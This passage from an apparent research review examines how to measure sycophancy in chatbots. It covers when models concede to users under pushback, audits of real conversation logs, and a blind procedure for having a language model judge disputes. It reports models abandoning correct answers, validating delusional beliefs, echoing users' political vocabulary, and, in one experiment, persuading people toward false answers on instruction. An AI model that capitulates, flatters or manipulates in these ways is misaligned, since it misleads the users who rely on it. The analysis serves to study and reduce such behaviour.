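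Evidence from inside the models supports the trade-off more directly. Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small open models, selecting them using only examples of deference to mistaken users. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. On one of their question sets, Ma and colleagues similarly found that 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding to pressure were also among the 50 most involved in updating on evidence.

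The results of Pulipaka and colleagues suggest the opposite. In simulated conversations with eight models, an instruction to put accuracy first reduced how often models gave in to pressure, from an average of 33% of the sycophancy scenarios to 5%. With or without the instruction, every model updated whenever the user supplied valid new evidence. The instruction's harm may be hard to see in these scenarios, since the evidence was explicit and the models already updated every time without the instruction. The harm was large in the experiment by Basta and colleagues, where users who were right offered no argument. An anti-sycophancy instruction seems to do the most damage when a user is right but says little, which is also the hardest case to recognize in a log.

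Training can also move a model's threshold in the opposite direction. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model's input didn't show which users these were. The team tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict, using the community's verdict as the correct answer.

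For every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users, the trained model cleared 3 to 4 percentage points more of the people whom the community had judged at fault. It also cleared more of those who were not at fault. Raising the share from 0 to 50% lowered the model's threshold for clearing someone by 0.46 according to one automated judge and 0.69 according to another, while d′, which measures how well the model distinguished the two groups, stayed level or rose slightly. Explicitly asking the model to say if they were wrong gave people almost no protection against this shift. The change barely showed up on a standard "are you sure" test.

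This result is consistent with the effect of Basta's instruction, although it doesn't come from an experiment on pushback and a Reddit verdict is a weaker standard than a reference answer. Prompts and training easily change how readily a model concedes, but it is harder to improve the model's ability to tell correct pushback from incorrect pushback. If a deployed chatbot's concession rate changes suddenly while the mix of users and errors stays the same, the change is therefore more likely to reflect a new threshold for conceding than a new ability to judge whether users are right.

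### Different behaviors behind the same flip

Some benchmarks count flips, meaning any changes of position, regardless of what prompted them. SYCON Bench (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) records when a model first abandons its stance during five rounds of disagreement and how often it changes sides. Its users never give a valid reason to change, so every flip in this benchmark can reasonably count against the model.

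Pulipaka and colleagues applied SYCON's method to 55 scenarios in which the user does supply evidence, and it recorded a flip in 25 of them. The team's judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those conversations, because the model had revised its position in response to the evidence. It failed the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the update. Among the 30 conversations without a flip, the judge also failed nine in which the model had steadily accommodated the user without changing sides. The team was using SYCON outside its intended setting, with its own judge as the standard of comparison, so the result is weak evidence about SYCON's value as a test of persistence. It does show that an analyst who counted flips in ordinary conversations, where some users bring evidence, would mistake some warranted updates for capitulation and miss accommodation that involves no flip.

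When a model withdraws an earlier concession, the withdrawal doesn't show who was right. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) studied eight models over several turns and found that, on questions with a known answer, only 23% of these withdrawals restored the correct answer. In the rest, the model named another answer or took no position.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) examined what models do when they change their answers. They gave eleven models the same question, committed answer and follow-up, with and without a line of pushback, and measured the difference. In the arithmetic part of the study, the model had to follow a small program with two counters through many rounds and say whether a value ended up above a threshold.

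Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers under pushback, but quite differently. Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. Its replies contained visible numerical work 15% of the time without pushback and 70% to 91% of the time under most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the recalculated replies ended on the correct side. When the user expressed a fairly confident contrary opinion, Sonnet changed its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones.

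Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any work, and the same contrary opinion made it abandon right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In one case, it had correctly traced 54 rounds of the program. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value.

A concession that comes with actual recalculation is therefore more likely to be warranted than one that comes with only an apology or a promise to check. However, the evidence is limited to arithmetic and mostly to these two models, and written reasoning can also make a model hold on to a mistake. In one round, the researchers planted a derivation containing an error, and Sonnet 4.6 became less likely to abandon the wrong answer under a bare challenge than when it had only stated that answer.

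The wording of the pushback also changes which models look sycophantic. Huang and Zhang used 240 moral vignettes, for which they assumed no correct answer, to compare users who stated the opposite opinion with users who challenged the answer without stating an opinion. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated (correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini moved by 38 percentage points under a contrary opinion and by 5 under a mild challenge, while Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22. If one company's users tend to write "No, it was 1934" and another's "Are you sure?", comparing their chatbots' concession rates could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

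### Models arguing with live people

The users in these experiments were scripts or language models, and real people may argue better or give up sooner. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a model, for up to five minutes per question. Each question had two options, one of them objectively correct, and participants were right about half the time before the discussion.

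In the first experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, even if it was false. The experiment therefore shows how readily people give way to a model, but not how readily the model would give way to them without that instruction.

In the final discussion, in which the model always disagreed with the participant, 79% of participants switched to the model's answer. The researchers had deliberately picked a question that each participant felt unsure about, which probably explains part of the high rate. Participants were no better at resisting false answers than true ones. They switched 82% of the time when the model argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for the true one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their accuracy on this question was 51% before the discussion and 47% after it.

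The outcome of a logged dispute is therefore poor evidence of who was right. A user who drops an objection may have learned something or may have been talked out of a correct answer. A count of the assistant's concessions misses the second case, which harms the user as much as a capitulation does.

### Applying the rates to a log

H and F measured in an experiment may not hold in a log of the same model, so using them to calculate how many of the logged concessions were warranted may give the wrong answer. Large differences between models should still appear in real conversations. Llama 3.3 70B, which conceded to 98.8% of wrong users under plain disagreement, is very unlikely to discriminate as well in practice as GPT-6 Luna, which conceded to 4.0%. Smaller differences may not carry over, because the wording of the pushback strongly affects how models rank.

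The exact rates are much less likely to carry over to real logs, first of all because the balance between right and wrong users would probably be different. GPT-6 Luna gave consistent answers to 1,454 questions and got 148 (about 10%) wrong. Basta and colleagues used nearly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is sensible for estimating H and F, but a log of conversations about these questions would have the same balance only if users were about nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. Huang's WildChat figures suggest that they are less than twice as likely, so perhaps 15% of the objections would come from users who were right.

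Based on the rates for plain disagreement, 92% of GPT-6 Luna's concessions would be warranted in the balanced experiment, compared with 67% in such a log. For Ministral 8B, the share would fall from 60% to 21%.

Basta and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered consistently, which excluded between 14% (GPT-6 Luna Pro) and 33% (Ministral 3B) of the comparable questions. In Huang and Zhang's moral vignettes, pushback moved models almost 40 percentage points more on items they answered inconsistently than on items they answered consistently. Logs include both kinds of question, so H and F are probably both higher in logs. It is unclear whether d′ is higher or lower.

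The right and wrong answers also came from different questions. A model may be less sure of its answers to the questions it gets wrong, even if it answers them consistently, and may therefore concede more readily on those questions whether or not the user is right. That would inflate d′. The results also depend on which wrong answer the user suggests, because an implausible one is easier to reject. Shapira and colleagues addressed this by having their users endorse the wrong option that another model rated most plausible, which is probably closer to the mistakes people make.

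Finally, the scripted users were unusual. They always named an answer, never gave an argument, and, when right, were exactly right. A real user may know only that something is wrong. The models asked a clarifying question in 16.9% of conversations but never got a reply. A real user's reply might have settled the matter, for instance by mentioning the plaque.

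## Published audits of real conversations

Unlike the experiments, logs of deployed chatbots contain people with their own reasons for objecting, but they don't record who was right. Academic teams and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, have published audits of such logs, and their results are easy to mistake for measurements of sycophantic capitulation. How much an audit reveals about capitulation depends mostly on whether and how the researchers determined who was right.

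### How often users object

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users give without being asked. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 models, and kept 223 after removing non-English and offensive ones. About a third of these (77) contained feedback, with 101 instances in all.

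| What the user does | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and gives a correction | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without a correction | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Gives positive feedback | "Thank you" | 9 |

Most pushback falls into the two categories in which the user points out an error, which together make up 31 of the 101 instances. The true number could be higher, because "Are you sure?" is also pushback, or lower, because "No, I wanted you to..." may only clarify what the user wants, like the request for a vegan lasagne.

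The team then had a language model search for the same categories. It found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat and 454 of the first 1,000 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two logs seem similar, but these counts are poor estimates of how common feedback is. On the hand-labeled conversations, only 58 of the 134 instances the model flagged were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real ones. It also never used the category for errors pointed out without a correction, so the counts are especially unreliable for bare objections.

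Don-Yehiya and colleagues in effect took the user's word about who was right. Their instructions to the model describe the categories as responses to "errors in assistant utterances", and in one training experiment they used answers that users had called wrong as examples of bad answers. This may be reasonable for training data, where some noise is tolerable, but an analyst who used the categories to study concessions would be assuming from the start that the complaining user was right.

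Users also let many errors pass. For comparison, the team cites a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot in which annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 instances of feedback. A study of pushback misses the errors that nobody mentions, even if its labels are accurate.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) is a much larger audit. It covers 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. A language model labeled the user's messages. Of the replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% either asked for support or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging"). Biswas and Lin state that the transcript doesn't establish whether the user's doubts were correct.

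They also found that users' doubts cluster in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. A concession rate per pushback therefore gives a lot of weight to fairly few argumentative conversations, so an analyst should probably report a rate per conversation as well.

The chatbot's own sources will rarely settle these disputes. In the audit, 31.9% of the answers cited an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.46% included a link or other source that a reader could open. Exporting the conversations may have removed some sources, but an analyst working from the same records can't open those either.

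### Anthropic's guidance study

Anthropic's guidance study comes closer to measuring what happens after a user objects. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether Claude had behaved sycophantically, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, would "maintain positions when challenged", gave praise in proportion to the merit of the user's ideas, and spoke frankly. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

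People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across the study, the grader found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic attributes the difference to Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, combined with users giving it only one side of the story.

The criterion about maintaining positions makes the doubling hard to interpret. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one, and Claude advises against it. The user replies that the secure job ends in June anyway, and Claude changes its advice. Claude had a good reason to abandon its position, but a grader that applied the criterion literally would still flag the change, while a more careful one would let it pass. The company's one-sentence summary of the criteria doesn't cover users who turn out to be right,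 or specify how the grader should treat such cases.

As a rough calculation, suppose the grader would flag 9% of conversations with pushback even if Claude never conceded in them. Suppose also that 15% of users who push back are right, and that Claude concedes to 46% of those who are right and 4% of those who are wrong, the rates Basta and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Luna under plain disagreement. Claude would then concede in about 10% of conversations with pushback, and two thirds of those concessions would be warranted. If the grader counted every concession as a failure to maintain a position, it would flag about 18% of conversations with pushback, the same as the published figure.

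The grader may not have worked this way, because the rates come from another company's model answering exam questions, and Sonnet 4.5 can presumably recognize some good reasons for changing advice. But the doubling could come either from a chatbot that mostly concedes to users who are right or from one that caves to users who are wrong.

The gap has other possible explanations. Relationship conversations have both more pushback and more sycophancy than the rest, which would produce a gap even if pushback had no effect. Judging by the published figures, this accounts for only about one of the nine percentage points. Conversations with pushback are probably also longer, which gives Claude more opportunities to be sycophantic. And since the rates describe whole conversations, they don't show whether the sycophantic reply came before or after the objection.

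Some details support Anthropic's reading. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. The company also identified typical forms of pushback that led to sycophancy, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail. Criticism alone gives Claude little reason to change its mind. Added detail is harder to judge, because users know far more about their own relationships than Claude does, and some of it is real evidence.

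The study mostly applies a standard that doesn't require knowing who was right. One of its examples of sycophancy is agreeing, after hearing only one side, that the user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. That verdict is too confident even if the partner is manipulative. The 9% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often Claude is more agreeable than the evidence supports, as far as an automated grader can judge. It can't be converted into a count of sycophantic capitulations, because much personal advice has no correct answer for Claude to abandon.

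### A tool that releases only totals

Anthropic's teams use a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, for studies of this kind. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. It groups similar answers to open-ended questions, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The researcher sees only the descriptions and the counts, and the tool drops any group that contains too few conversations or accounts.

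In a 2026 pilot program, Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies with the tool: a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The company reported in August that the results depend on how a researcher words a question, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The groups therefore tested their questions first on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's own conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

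Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that when a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even with almost no evidence. Asked about users' attitudes toward running, it might conclude that someone dislikes running because they wanted book recommendations. Similarly, asking "How did Claude give in to the user?" would probably lead it to find some form of capitulation in every conversation. Anthropic recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

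The descriptions also tend to be too negative. Anthropic warns that the tool may describe mere agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct, unhedged answer as "overconfidence". A warranted concession is also agreement with the user, so the tool could label it sycophantic, and an analyst could not use the descriptions to tell warranted concessions from capitulation.

The tool's published accuracy doesn't resolve this either. In the original validation, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the group the tool had assigned them to, but that test covered only questions about a conversation's topic, not questions about the model's behavior. Anthropic asks researchers not to cite the original paper's accuracy figures in support of results about behavior.

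These warnings mostly concern open-ended questions. The company recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and the guidance study used a classifier for its sycophancy rates. The researchers also revised the grader's instructions repeatedly. So the study avoids the worst of these problems, but its rates still depend on wording that no outsider can test against the conversations.

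An early result from the Oxford group makes it harder to compare models. According to Anthropic, Claude's refusals and disagreements tended to occur in the same conversations as pushback from users. If disagreement provokes pushback, a new version of Claude that contradicts users more often will also have more opportunities to concede, so it could concede more often despite being less sycophantic.

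A researcher with access to the tool could get better results from several narrow questions than from one broad question about sycophancy. Claude could record separately whether the user disputed an answer, whether the assistant adopted the user's position, and whether the user supplied a new fact or argument, with "not applicable" as an option for each. The combined counts would give a fair idea of how many concessions were based on reasons, but wouldn't show how many were warranted.

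### Agreement without an objection

Some of the most harmful agreement in real conversations involves no pushback from the user. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that Claude might be undermining people's beliefs, values or actions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and Anthropic validated the ratings against human labels. The most common severe form was "reality distortion", where Claude might, for example, confirm a delusional belief. It appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, while milder reality distortion, which includes validating questionable beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 60.

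Unlike the audits of user feedback, this one involves some judgment about who was right, because the rater has to decide whether a belief is questionable or delusional. That judgment is probably safe when the theory is wild enough. But in one of the company's own examples, a user with generic symptoms suspects a rare disease, and Claude confirms the diagnosis without caveats. The rater should call this severe even though the user may actually have the disease, so the rating depends on whether the evidence justified Claude's confidence, not on whether the diagnosis was true.

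Anthropic found that reality distortion most often arose through sycophantic validation. Users typically asked for a verdict ("am I wrong?") and accepted it with minimal pushback. Claude had never held a different position in these exchanges, so it had nothing to concede. An analyst who looks only for concessions will therefore miss much of the sycophancy that matters most, and a low concession rate is weak evidence that a chatbot isn't sycophantic.

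User ratings don't fill this gap. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favorably.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler form of agreement in WildChat. They compiled 60 pairs of terms that American conservatives and liberals use for the same things, such as "death tax" and "estate tax". They then scored the user's words and the chatbot's words in each conversation from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms), excluding conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective.

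In 7,674 political conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's score. The figure was the same after the team controlled for topic, country and model version. It was 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same user.

Both terms in a pair refer to the same thing, so a chatbot can describe the tax accurately with either. Bisbee and colleagues interpret the pattern as pandering. A more ordinary explanation is that replies tend to reuse the words of the question, as people's replies do. The team acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that differences in users' intentions could explain some of the association. The result is good evidence that a chatbot's vocabulary follows the user's in real conversations, but it has little bearing on whether the chatbot gives up correct answers.

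### Audits that judged who was right

At least one 2026 study of real conversations did try to determine who was right. In the WildChat study by Huang, described earlier, a language model judged whether the chatbot was correct.

The published rates also give a rough estimate of p, the share of pushbacks that come from users who are right. The judging model rated the chatbot wrong in roughly a quarter of the exchanges, and users pushed back somewhat more often in those, so about 30% of pushbacks followed a position rated incorrect. That is twice the 15% assumed in the calculation for the guidance study. With p at 30%, the warranted share of concessions under plain disagreement would rise from 67% to about 83% for GPT-6 Luna and from 21% to 39% for Ministral 8B.

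This estimate is shaky. Huang had not planned the analysis by correctness in advance, and no human checked the verdicts. Most of the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots probably made more mistakes than they do now. The study also uses "incorrect" broadly. When the chatbot had challenged the user, "incorrect" often meant that the chatbot's objection or refusal was unwarranted, which doesn't always make the user's claim true.

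The other limitation is that Huang studied users and simulations of them, so the analysis stops at the user's objection. It doesn't cover whether the chatbot then gave way, which is needed to calculate H or F.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) shows that people can confirm such judgments in real logs if the subject is narrow enough. The researchers searched WildChat's programming conversations for users who seemed to misunderstand how the assistant worked or what it could do. Language models flagged candidates, and human annotators confirmed the final labels. The researchers could recognize the mistakes because they knew what the assistant could do. They wouldn't have that kind of knowledge in a dispute about, for example, the history of a local bridge.

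The chatbots explicitly refused only a minority of the requests based on such misunderstandings. In other cases they hedged, or offered an alternative without explaining why. None of this counts as concession, because the users weren't disputing an earlier answer. But it suggests that real replies to mistaken users often neither agree with them nor correct them. A classifier whose only labels are "conceded" and "held firm" would mislabel these replies.

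To measure H and F for real users, an audit must establish, for the same conversations, whether the user objected, who was right, and whether the chatbot conceded. None of these audits establishes all three. Huang's sample comes closest, and reading the chatbot's next reply in each conversation would show whether it conceded. But the sample contains only about 250 pushbacks, and the judging model labeled the chatbot wrong in perhaps 75 of them. An estimate of H from 75 cases would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even if all the model's labels were correct.

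## Having a language model check both positions

To count capitulations in a log, an analyst has to establish who was right in each dispute, and a large log contains too many disputes for people to look up. A language model can act as the checker instead. It receives the two positions from a conversation and decides which is correct, ideally without learning who held which. Checkers tend to mistake warranted concessions for capitulations when the user knew something that language models don't, and this bias is hard to remove.

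### The procedure

Suppose the user in the bridge example mentioned early in the conversation that they live in Westerby, an invented town. In May 2026 they ask when the bridge opened, and the chatbot answers 1932. They write, "No, it was 1934," and the chatbot apologizes and adopts the new date. The analyst's program handles this exchange in eight steps:

1. **Find the concession.** A classifier looks for a message that disputes the previous answer, followed by a reply that adopts the user's position. This exchange qualifies.
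2. **Extract the two claims.** The program copies "1932" from the chatbot's first answer and "1934" from the user's objection.
3. **Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone.** The results are "The road bridge in Westerby opened in 1932" and "The road bridge in Westerby opened in 1934," both with the date of the conversation attached.
4. **Hide the speakers and the outcome.** The checker doesn't see the objection, the apology, or labels such as "user" and "assistant".
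5. **Put the claims in random order.** In this case 1934 becomes claim A.
6. **Let the checker search for evidence.** It might open a newspaper archive and a council web page, and it has to quote the passages it relies on.
7. **Ask for a verdict.** The options are that A is correct, B is correct, both are wrong, both are defensible, or the checker cannot tell.
8. **Swap the order and repeat.** A fresh session gets 1932 as claim A. If the two sessions favor different dates, the program records "cannot tell".

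The program then looks up who made which claim and labels the concession.

| Verdict | What the checker might have found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The user's claim is correct | The bridge opened in 1934 | Warranted concession |
| The chatbot's claim is correct | The bridge opened in 1932 | Sycophantic capitulation |
| Both are wrong | The bridge opened in 1933 | Neither |
| Both are defensible | It opened to pedestrians in 1932 and to cars in 1934 | Neither |
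| Cannot tell | No source gives a date | Unresolved |

If the user only asks "Are you sure?", there is no rival claim to extract, so the checker can judge only whether the first answer was correct.

The early steps can go wrong before the checker runs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations, then had GPT-4o-mini identify those containing feedback. Even with an improved prompt, the model found only 35.9% of them, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were real feedback. Newer models probably do better, but a classifier that misses mostly mild objections would still give the analyst an unrepresentative set of disputes.

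Extraction and rewriting can also introduce errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported claims to 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries, even though they were given the source document. Extracting one disputed date is easier than summarizing a document, but a rewriting model might still drop a qualifier or correct an apparent error without flagging it. The program can catch some of these errors by requiring the extractor to copy the words exactly and checking whether they appear in the log.

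A rewriting model also needs more than the disputed messages, because the name of the town appears only near the start of the conversation. *DeepFact* (2026) solves a similar problem in checking long research reports by having its checking agent read the whole report to find the context of each claim. But it's sensible to cut the conversation off just after the objection, so that the rewriting model's input doesn't show which side prevailed.

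### Why the checker shouldn't see the conversation

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) provides the main evidence against the simpler method of giving the checker the whole conversation and asking whether the user was right. Kim and Khashabi tested eight models on multiple-choice questions to which two models had given different answers, one of them correct. In the first setting, a model gave its answer and then received the rival answer, with full reasoning, as a follow-up message. In the second, the same model received the question and both answers at once and had to pick the more accurate one.

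Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a follow-up than when they judged the two answers side by side. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned 49.6% of its correct answers in the follow-up setting and 25.7% in the side-by-side setting. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 26.8% and 35.7%.

Judging side by side also made most models less likely to accept a correction. Maverick adopted a correct rival answer 80.6% of the time when it came as a follow-up, but only 55.6% of the time when Maverick judged both answers together. Its d′ fell from about 0.87 to 0.79, while GPT-4.1's rose from about 0.70 to 0.85. The format mostly changes how readily a model sides with the challenger, and only slightly changes how well it distinguishes correct challenges from incorrect ones.

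So the experiment is a good reason to judge the dispute outside the conversation, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate. In the judging setting, the models adopted right rival answers only 24.6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. On an equal mix of the two, they would pick the correct answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The questions were hard, since models had disagreed on them, and the models couldn't search and were judging their own mistakes. GPT-4.1 accepted only 39.7% of the correct rival answers, which suggests that a model is a poor checker of its own logs.

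Attributing a claim to a speaker can change a model's verdict on it. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) showed models the same question and answer in two forms. One asked "Is this statement correct?" The other turned the text into a short dialogue and asked whether the speaker who gave the answer was correct. In the dialogue form, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose by 15.8 percentage points on correct answers and fell by 18.0 points on incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy hardly changed (from 60.4% to 59.2%) because it had become more likely to call answers correct, whether or not they were.

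The two changes add up to a shift of 33.8 points toward agreement. The five models in the final version of the study shifted by 15.9 points on average, regardless of direction. The direction depended on the subject. GPT-4o became far more skeptical of speakers on graduate-level science (53 points) and far more deferential to them on Reddit posts about personal conflicts (58 points). An analyst whose checker saw the speakers might conclude that users are usually right about relationships and usually wrong about physics, even though the checker caused the difference.

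The speaker labels in chatbot logs are particularly risky. In one test, GPT-4o-mini shifted toward agreement by about 30 points when the speaker was called "User" and by about 12 when the speaker was called "LLM". Changing the speaker's gender or apparent ethnicity had much less effect.

A checker can also favor the chatbot's side if the prompt presents that side as the checker's own. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-4o committed to a planted view on moral dilemmas 80.6% of the time when the prompt called that view the model's own earlier judgment, compared with 10.8% when the wording was neutral. The effect was weaker in newer models. Neutral labels such as "claim A" avoid both problems.

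Users' phrasing also shows which position is theirs, so removing the labels isn't enough. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sorts the ways people present an opinion into 21 types, which vary in things like confidence, claimed expertise, outside sources and stakes. These types are a useful checklist for the rewriting step. For example, "I've been a civil engineer here for 30 years and it was definitely 1934" should produce the same sentence as "wasn't it 1934?"

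It is less clear whether the checker should see the user's reasons. In the follow-up setting, Kim and Khashabi's models adopted 31.7% of right rival answers and 16.4% of wrong ones when they saw the answer alone. With the full reasoning, they adopted 66.4% and 45.2%. Based on these averages, the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones barely changed (d′ of 0.50 and 0.54), so the arguments mostly made them more willing to switch. It therefore seems better to leave out the arguments but pass on anything the checker could look up. If the user mentioned a plaque on the bridge, the checker can be told that the plaque exists but not which date it supports.

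### Searching for evidence

A checker that relies on memory often does little better than chance when the facts are recent. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club an athlete plays for. The models judged whether claims stating either the current or the outdated fact were accurate. Without search, they judged 46% to 58% of the claims correctly, excluding those they declined to judge. With search, they judged 77% to 98% correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna did best when it used its own web search. The facts were chosen so that memory would fail, so search will help less in disputes about older and better-known facts.

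A model that can search may still answer without reading the pages it finds. In August 2026, the team asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the pages, and said yes, citing PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. When all the models searched the same saved results, 6.4% of the answers given without opening a page were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened.

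Putting the right page into the prompt helped a lot. On 50 claims about athletes' former clubs, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt. This is why the checker is required to open and quote its sources. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy also depends on how the prompt organizes the evidence.

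Published accuracy figures for fact-checking systems can be misleading here. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports 95.2% accuracy for a search-based system on FEVER, a standard set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and 87.3% on a set of scientific claims. But the system labels a claim "unsupported" both when the evidence refutes it and when there is too little evidence. The difference matters in a dispute between two dates, because finding no source for 1934 doesn't show that the bridge opened in 1932. A checker of this kind could label both dates unsupported.

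Evidence is often missing for obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. The share of claims that the audit could confirm fell from 94% for the best-known subjects to 56% for the most obscure. The share it found to be false stayed below 2%, so nearly all of the drop came from claims it could not verify. Claims about a local bridge may well be in this group. If the checker had to choose a date, it would probably choose the one that models tend to give, which is presumably where the chatbot's 1932 came from.

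The format of the verdict also affects the result. Without search, Luna endorsed false claims 17.5 percentage points less often when Walters and colleagues required a fixed answer line with a "cannot verify" option than when it answered in free prose.

Search can compromise users' privacy. A query about the bridge is harmless, but one about a user's medication or employer sends part of a private conversation to a search company. An analyst who isn't allowed to read the log may not be allowed to send such queries either, and may have to use a saved collection of reference works instead.

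### When the user knows something that models don't

The checker and the chatbot were probably trained on much of the same text. If the user was right, the chatbot's original answer was wrong, and whatever caused that error may also affect the checker. The knowledge they share helps the checker when the user was wrong, since it gave the chatbot its correct answer. A checker that resembles the chatbot will therefore fail mostly in cases where the user was right, by labeling warranted concessions as capitulations.

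In their study with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether models have trouble judging the errors they can't fix. The errors included swapped programming libraries and reversed causes and effects. A model revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's correction and once without. A judge compared the two revisions without seeing the correction.

The cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error are the most informative, because the judge should always prefer that revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred it 80.9% of the time when the small model Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had. The errors that Gemini 3 Flash did not fix without feedback were presumably harder for a related and only somewhat stronger judge to detect.

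In a second comparison, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions that were both written by Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors that it had been able to fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors that it had fixed only when told how. The second group resembles the disputes in which a chatbot most depends on its user's correction. A checker that performed this way would miss more than a quarter of the warranted concessions in those disputes. The test doesn't show how often the checker would side with a mistaken user, since all the feedback was correct.

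The results on real feedback look much worse. The team repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for revisions by Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for those by Qwen3-8B.

These two figures don't measure a checker's accuracy, because "fixed" here means that an automated grader thought the revision had done what the user asked. Nobody established that the user was right, and if a user demanded a false change, the judge was correct to reject it. The grader was also unreliable on this material, where its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

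Style also explains part of the problem. Revisions made without feedback tended to polish tone and formatting, and the judge seemed to reward that. When the team showed the judge an original answer and a corrupted version that differed in little besides the planted error, the judge preferred the original 97% to 99% of the time. This strongly supports rewriting the two claims so that they differ only in the disputed point. Formatting can't affect a comparison between "opened in 1932" and "opened in 1934", although the checker still has to recall the date or look it up.

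### How the bias changes the result

Model A, from the example with 1,000 pushbacks, made 600 concessions, of which 450 were warranted. Suppose a checker judges 70% of the users who were right to be right, and 10% of those who were wrong. It labels 315 + 15 = 330 concessions as warranted, so the analyst reports a warranted share of 55% when the true share is 75%.

There appear to be 270 capitulations, although there were only 150. Half of the 270 are corrections that the checker failed to recognize. If the company trained its next model to avoid the behavior in those 270 conversations, half of the training examples would teach it to disagree with users who were right.

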